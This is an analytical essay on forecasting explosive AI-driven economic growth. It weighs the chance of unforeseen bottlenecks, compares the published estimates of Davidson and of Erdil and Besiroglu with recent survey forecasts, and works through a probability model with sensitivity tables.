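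Independent arguments can reduce the risk of a hidden flaw. In the case of the accelerator, physicists argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. They also made a separate argument that holds even if the first is wrong. If such black holes were stable, the ones that cosmic rays produce would have destroyed dense stars that we still observe.

The case for explosive growth seems to have similar support, since Erdil and Besiroglu offer three arguments for it: increasing returns, fast growth in digital workers, and the one-off gain from automation. If research turned out to have low returns, the other two arguments could still hold. But none of the three includes an input that nobody has listed, and all three would fail if such an input were essential and slow to expand. Having three arguments therefore protects much less against an unidentified bottleneck than against other mistakes.

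### A defensible range

A probability of roughly 20% to 40% for a bottleneck that nobody has named is easier to defend than a figure outside that range. The simplest counts of past bottlenecks give 25% to 50%. There are reasons to go lower, including checks on land, energy and capital and the fact that AI may help find substitutes, but probably not much lower, because the forecasts extrapolate far beyond past growth rates and many inputs are untested. The size of these adjustments is a matter of judgement.

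Davidson's 25% for an unanticipated bottleneck is within this range. Besiroglu appears more optimistic. In 2024 he gave explosive growth about a three-in-four chance if AI could replace most workers, which leaves about a one-in-four chance that any obstacle, including regulation, would prevent it. He was speaking loosely, since moments later he put the overall chance this century at close to 80%, when it should be lower than the chance that assumes AI can replace most workers. The rough agreement between Davidson and Besiroglu adds little confidence, because both rely on much the same history and neither has a second case of an economy that ran out of something other than labour.

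## How the uncertainty should change a forecast

To forecast explosive growth, a forecaster needs to define it and estimate the chance that AI replaces human workers, the chance that growth would then accelerate if nothing got in the way, and the chance of an unnamed bottleneck. With rough but reasonable estimates of the first two, a 20% to 40% chance of an unnamed bottleneck lowers the probability of explosive growth this century from about 55% to between 35% and 45%.

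### What the published figures are conditional on

Published probabilities of explosive growth differ widely, partly because some are conditional on AI having already replaced workers, while others include the chance that it never does.

| Source | Outcome | Assuming | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main text | Explosive growth | AI that replaces workers | More than 1/3 |
| Davidson, main text | Explosive growth this century | Nothing | More than 10% |
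| Davidson, appendix | More than ten years of 30% growth, starting before 2100 | AI that replaces workers | About 60% |
| Davidson, appendix | The same | Nothing | About 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, conclusion | At least one year of 30% growth this century | AI that does most or all tasks | About even |
| Epoch AI, summary | Automation and then explosive growth this century | Nothing | About even, or slightly better |

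Davidson gives both the 10% and the 30%, and neither assumes that the AI arrives. In the main text he gives only lower bounds. He puts the chance of sufficiently advanced AI in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it then causes explosive growth at more than a third, which multiply to more than 10%. He also thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a bottleneck prevents 30% growth.

He gives his best guesses in an appendix, starting with a 45% chance that by 2080 AI can do any job a skilled person could do remotely. He bases this mostly on a colleague's estimate of when enough computing power will be affordable, with less weight on a survey of AI researchers and his own study of historical analogies. He multiplies the 45% by the 60% chance that such AI leads to explosive growth, and allows a 2% chance of explosive growth from some other cause if the AI doesn't arrive. The total is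 about 28%, which he rounds to 30%.

Davidson's 30% includes the chance that the AI never arrives, so it isn't directly comparable with the even odds that Erdil and Besiroglu give. If the AI does arrive, he puts the probability at 60%, slightly above theirs, and he says he would have chosen about 75% if he had not built the figure up from parts. His definition in the appendix is also stricter, since it requires growth per person to exceed 30% for more than ten years, while theirs requires only one year of such growth in total output. The difference in optimism is therefore larger than the difference between 60% and 50%. But Davidson attaches little importance to the exact number, and says that "on a different day" his overall 30% might be as low as 15% or as high as 60%.

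Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate also varies between passages. In their conclusion, they call explosive growth about as likely as not if AI automates nearly everything. In their introduction, and in Epoch AI's summary, the even odds cover automation and explosive growth together, and the summary concludes that the odds are "slightly better than even". These figures agree only if automation this century is almost certain. If the chance of automation were 80%, even odds overall would require about a 63% chance of explosive growth given automation. They commit most clearly to a lower bound, calling any probability below 20% unreasonably low given AI that can do most or all tasks.

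In his review of Davidson's study, Benjamin Jones declined to give a number but called 30% growth very unlikely. He objected partly to how long it would last, since a century of 30% growth would multiply income per person about 250 billion times. He accepted that a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible. Moll and Imas think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely, but they consider only the next ten to fifteen years, so someone could agree with them and still expect explosive growth by 2100.

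### What economists and forecasters expect

In the best survey Davidson could find when writing in 2021, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100. Their answers implied that the chance of explosive growth was far below 1%. But the organisers had shown them growth data only for the twentieth century and had not mentioned AI. The experts also rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. Davidson thought they might have given higher probabilities if asked about AI directly.

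A newer survey did ask. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, collected forecasts of US growth between October 2025 and February 2026 from economists, people who work on AI or AI policy, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents spent about eight hours on average. They gave one forecast of growth as they expected it and another for a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows median forecasts of annual growth for 2045–2049:

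| Group | Expected growth | Growth after rapid AI progress | Range after rapid progress (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% |

The typical economist therefore sees only a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s will exceed 7%, even if AI surpasses people at most tasks twenty years earlier. The chance of 30% growth must be lower. That estimate is hard to reconcile with even odds of explosive growth, and Davidson's objection to the earlier survey no longer explains the difference.

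However, the scenario is less extreme than the one in the growth models. It covers "most" tasks rather than all of them, and a few essential human tasks could hold growth down for decades, as they do in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation. The respondents also forecast growth only for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so their forecasts would not cover a boom that began in 2032 and ended in 2040.

The survey also can't show how small a chance its respondents give to 30% growth, because they reported their 10th and 90th percentiles, which don't distinguish a 5% chance from one in ten thousand. When Karger and colleagues combined the answers into a single distribution for each group, they capped growth at 10%, although some of the AI experts had forecast much faster growth. They invited 4,866 experts but ended up with only 121, of whom 69 were economists. These economists were younger and less often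 cited than those invited, although weighting the answers to correct for differences in experience and location changed the results little.

The economists' written reasons are more useful than the medians for judging bottlenecks. The economists most often cited the decades that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took to spread. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Nearly all of these obstacles were already known, so the survey is good evidence that economists expect known obstacles to matter a great deal, but it provides little evidence about unknown ones.

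Karger and colleagues also found that forecasters disagreed about long-run growth mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Their different views of how fast AI would improve mattered much less, so more certainty about the pace of AI progress would leave most of the disagreement about growth in place.

### A worked forecast

One way to combine the parts is

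P = a × [m × b + (1 − m) × r]

P is the chance of at least one year of 30% growth this century. The other letters are:

- a, the chance that AI can replace workers early enough
- m, the chance that the growth mechanism works, so that growth would reach 30% if no other input ran short
- b, the chance that no bottleneck stops it first
- r, the chance of explosive growth by another route if the mechanism fails

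Each number is conditional on the events before it having happened, so b applies to a world where machines already do the work and growth is speeding up.

If a is 0.8, m is 0.75, b is 0.6 and r is 0.2, the main route has a 45% chance (0.75 × 0.6) once the AI exists. The other route adds 5 percentage points (0.25 × 0.2). It covers cases such as research with poor returns, where a one-off gain from very fast automation could still lift growth above 30% for a year. The total is 50% given the AI, and 40% overall (0.8 × 50%).

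These figures are illustrative, but there are two reasons to use 0.6 for b. It matches the 40% base rate that Erdil and Besiroglu took from history. A 30% chance of an unnamed bottleneck, the middle of the 20% to 40% range, and a 15% chance that one of the named candidates prevents explosive growth also give about 0.6 (0.7 × 0.85).

With no bottlenecks, the forecast would be 64%. The named candidates lower it to 55%, and a 30% chance of an unnamed bottleneck lowers it further to 40%. If that chance were 20%, the forecast would be 45%, and if it were 40%, the forecast would be 35%.

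The next table varies one number at a time. The range for b comes from the different ways of counting past bottlenecks, which gave a 25% to 75% chance of another one. The other ranges are judgements.

| Number | Main value | Range | Forecast over that range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: AI replaces workers | 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 25% to 48% |
| m: the growth mechanism works | 0.75 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 32% to 45% |
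| b: no early bottleneck | 0.6 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 19% to 49% |
| r: another route succeeds | 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 36% to 46% |

The bottleneck term, b, matters most. Raising it by ten percentage points adds 6 points to the forecast, compared with 5 for the same change in a, about 3 for m and 2 for r. It also has the widest range, because economists have studied it so little. An extra month of research on how fast suppliers can expand would probably improve the forecast more than another comparison of growth theories.

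The forecast ranges from 6%, with every number at the bottom of its range, to 69%, with every number at the top. Most views in the literature fit between these. A forecast of 90% is much harder to support because a, m and b would each need to be about 0.96, and nobody has strong enough evidence about inputs they have not listed to justify values that high.

### Bottlenecks with a common cause

The single number b covers many possible bottlenecks, and a small chance of each can add up to a large chance of at least one. Suppose there are four, each with a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth. If they are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one does is about 59%.

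The risks from different bottlenecks are unlikely to be independent. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that the most important common cause is how good large numbers of AI systems turn out to be at solving problems. Highly capable systems would reduce all the risks together by finding substitutes for scarce metals, designing better experiments and planning power grids, while less capable systems would struggle with all of these tasks.

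Suppose AI is equally likely to be good or poor at removing obstacles. If it is good, each of four bottlenecks independently has a 5% chance of preventing explosive growth, and if it is poor, each has a 35% chance. The average chance for each bottleneck is 20%. The chance that at least one prevents explosive growth is 19% in the good case and 82% in the poor case, which averages about 50%. If each bottleneck instead had an independent 20% chance, the figure would be 59%.

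| How the four risks are related | Chance of at least one bottleneck |
|---|---|
| Independent, 20% each | 59% |
| All 5% or all 35% | 50% |
| All 0% or all 40% | 44% |
| All four occur or none does | 20% |

Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds of explosive growth depend on correlation between the risks. They examined nine objections and judged five "unlikely" to block explosive growth and four "very unlikely". If the five have a 20% chance each and the four have 5% each, and all are independent, the chance that none of them blocks it is only 27%. To reach about 50%, the risks must be strongly correlated or close to the low end of what "unlikely" and "very unlikely" can mean. The argument is sound, but Erdil and Besiroglu do not estimate how strong the correlation is, so a large part of their final number rests on judgement.

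Because the bottlenecks are correlated, the outcome at one should also change a forecaster's estimate for the others. In the example with 5% and 35%, suppose AI gets past three of the four bottlenecks. That makes it more likely that AI is good at removing obstacles, so the chance that the fourth prevents explosive growth falls from 20% to 12%. If the first bottleneck prevents explosive growth instead, the chance that each of the others would also do so rises from 20% to 31%.

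Evidence about known limits can change the probability of an unknown bottleneck if it shows how well AI copes with shortages. For example, if engineers used AI to replace copper within two years, that would be a reason to worry less about materials nobody has examined. A calculation that the Earth receives plenty of sunlight would not be, because it shows only that sunlight is abundant.

### Peak growth and duration

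Some bottlenecks would end a boom early and others would only cap its speed, so a single probability of explosive growth omits much of their effect. Forecasters would do better to give separate estimates of how fast growth will become and how long it will last.

Davidson's appendix contains part of such a forecast. If an unanticipated bottleneck prevents explosive growth, he gives an 80% chance that growth has already passed 5% when it takes effect. His reasons are that large countries have grown faster than that before, and that 5% is much closer to today's rate than to 30%. He gives the other 20% to the possibility that the unknown bottleneck already slows growth today. He calls the split somewhat arbitrary. With his other figures, it implies the following once AI can replace workers:

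| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Explosive growth | 60% |
| A bottleneck stops growth between 5% and 30% | 16% |
| A bottleneck stops growth below 5% | 4% |
| AI does not tend to cause explosive growth | 20% |

Even if an unforeseen bottleneck prevents explosive growth, Davidson expects that growth would usually still be much faster than today's. At 5% a year, income doubles in fourteen years.

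How long the growth has to last changes the probabilities at least as much. The 40% in the worked forecast is for a single year of 30% growth. About 4 points of it come from the other route, a one-off gain that would run out within a decade. Ten years of 30% growth would make the economy about fourteen times larger. If bottlenecks appear as often relative to the size of the economy as they have in the past, there is roughly a 30% chance of meeting a new one during that expansion. Applying that risk to the remaining 36% leaves about a 25% chance of a full decade of 30% growth.

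Two decades of 30% growth would be harder still. Output would have to grow 190-fold, well beyond the hundredfold expansion of land and energy use that Erdil and Besiroglu think possible, so the economy would also need large gains in efficiency or resources from outside the Earth. Davidson and Benjamin Jones disagree much less about periods this long, because neither considers many decades of 30% growth likely.

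A slower boom can matter more than a faster one. Suppose one economy grows by 30% a year for five years and then by 3% a year for the next fifteen. After those twenty years, it is about 5.8 times as large. Another economy grows by 12% a year throughout and ends up 9.6 times as large, but only the first counts as explosive by Erdil and Besiroglu's definition. A government planning for pensions or electricity demand would need to know about both kinds of growth, and it could learn little about the second from the probability of explosive growth.

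### Does ignorance support either side?

Davidson argues that uncertainty also counts against confidently denying that explosive growth will happen, a view he calls the "ignorance story". The growth rate has risen greatly over history, nobody fully understands why, and about 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another rise. Someone who gives explosive growth a negligible chance has to reject every theory that makes it plausible, which takes considerable knowledge of what drives growth.

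This is a good reply to anyone who argues that, because economists may have missed a bottleneck, explosive growth will not happen. Unknown bottlenecks are a reason to trust the models less, but a forecaster then needs some other basis for a forecast, and that basis is unlikely to give explosive growth a probability near zero.

However, it is also unlikely to give a probability near 50%. History supports only a rough estimate. In the data Davidson uses, the growth rate twice rose tenfold in the sixty-nine centuries between 5000 BC and 1900, which suggests about a 3% chance in any one century. But the second rise took only five centuries, which suggests a chance of about 20%. Suppose a forecaster who trusts no growth model settles on 10%.

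Suppose there is a 30% chance that no existing model applies to an economy run by machines, and that explosive growth has a 10% chance in that case. An optimist whose models give explosive growth an 80% chance should lower that to 59%, and a sceptic whose models give it 2% should raise that to 4.4%. The optimist's forecast changes by more percentage points, but the sceptic's more than doubles, which could matter to someone preparing for an unlikely but enormous event.

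The result depends heavily on the 10% fallback. If the fallback were 40%, the optimist would end at 68% and the sceptic at 13%. Anyone who thinks AI is obviously different from every earlier technology will want the higher fallback, but the usual reason for thinking so, that AI can make labour accumulable, comes from the growth models the forecaster has stopped trusting.

Forecasts that use little theory are also very sensitive to small choices. Davidson built one that multiplies the growth rate by a ratio drawn from similar periods in the past each time the world economy grows by 60%. It builds on David Roodman's curve, which reaches 30% growth in 2043. When Davidson allowed slow periods to persist, as they have since 1960, the median date for explosive growth moved back by 30 to 50 years. Giving less weight to ancient data can delay it by up to 20 more years, so the median could fall anywhere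 from the 2070s to the 2110s. He adds that even these dates assume the basic idea of accelerating growth is correct.

Davidson gives a 25% chance to an unanticipated bottleneck, but only 2% to explosive growth from an unanticipated cause if advanced AI never arrives, though he says 5% to 10% would also be reasonable for the latter. It makes sense to rate the bottleneck as more likely, because it can come from any one of a great many inputs, while a new source of explosive growth would probably have to multiply the number or ability of minds. There are few known ways to do that, such as running copies of human brains on computers.

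Unknown discoveries could also provide substitutes for whatever runs short. The estimate of b should account for that possibility, which is one reason to keep the chance of an unnamed bottleneck below 40%.

### What faster AI progress changes

Most of these probabilities date from 2021 or 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares median forecasts for 2025 with the results on several tests. The typical error was modest. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, the forecasters expected 40% and the result was 40.7%. But their forecasts were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where the score rose from 24.5% to 72.6%.

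Such progress is a reason to raise a, the chance that AI can replace workers. If Davidson's 45% became 80% and nothing else changed, his overall probability would rise from about 28% to 48%. In the worked forecast, raising a from 0.8 to 0.95 lifts the result from 40% to 48%. Raising a to 1 would lift it only to 50%, so further progress in AI cannot take the result higher unless it also changes one of the other numbers.

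The underestimates are also a reason to question one part of the survey by Karger and colleagues. Superforecasters gave rapid progress by 2030 a 12.6% chance, the lowest of any group, and economists gave it 14%. If both groups are making the same kind of error, these figures are too low. Their forecasts of how rapid progress would affect growth are a separate matter, and nobody has been able to score those yet.

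Faster progress in AI could ease bottlenecks or make them worse. More capable AI is more likely to be good at finding ways round shortages, which is the favourable case in the correlation example. Results in mathematics are some evidence for this, though proofs don't require ore, permits or construction time. But faster progress also leaves less time to prepare. If AI can replace workers in 2032 instead of 2050, the world will have fewer power stations, chip factories and mines when demand for them jumps.

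To revise b, a forecaster would therefore look at suppliers instead of AI tests. If world electricity generation or copper production began to grow by 20% or 30% a year because AI had made it profitable, b should rise considerably. If prices rose several times over while supply grew by 5%, b should fall, even if AI had become very capable.
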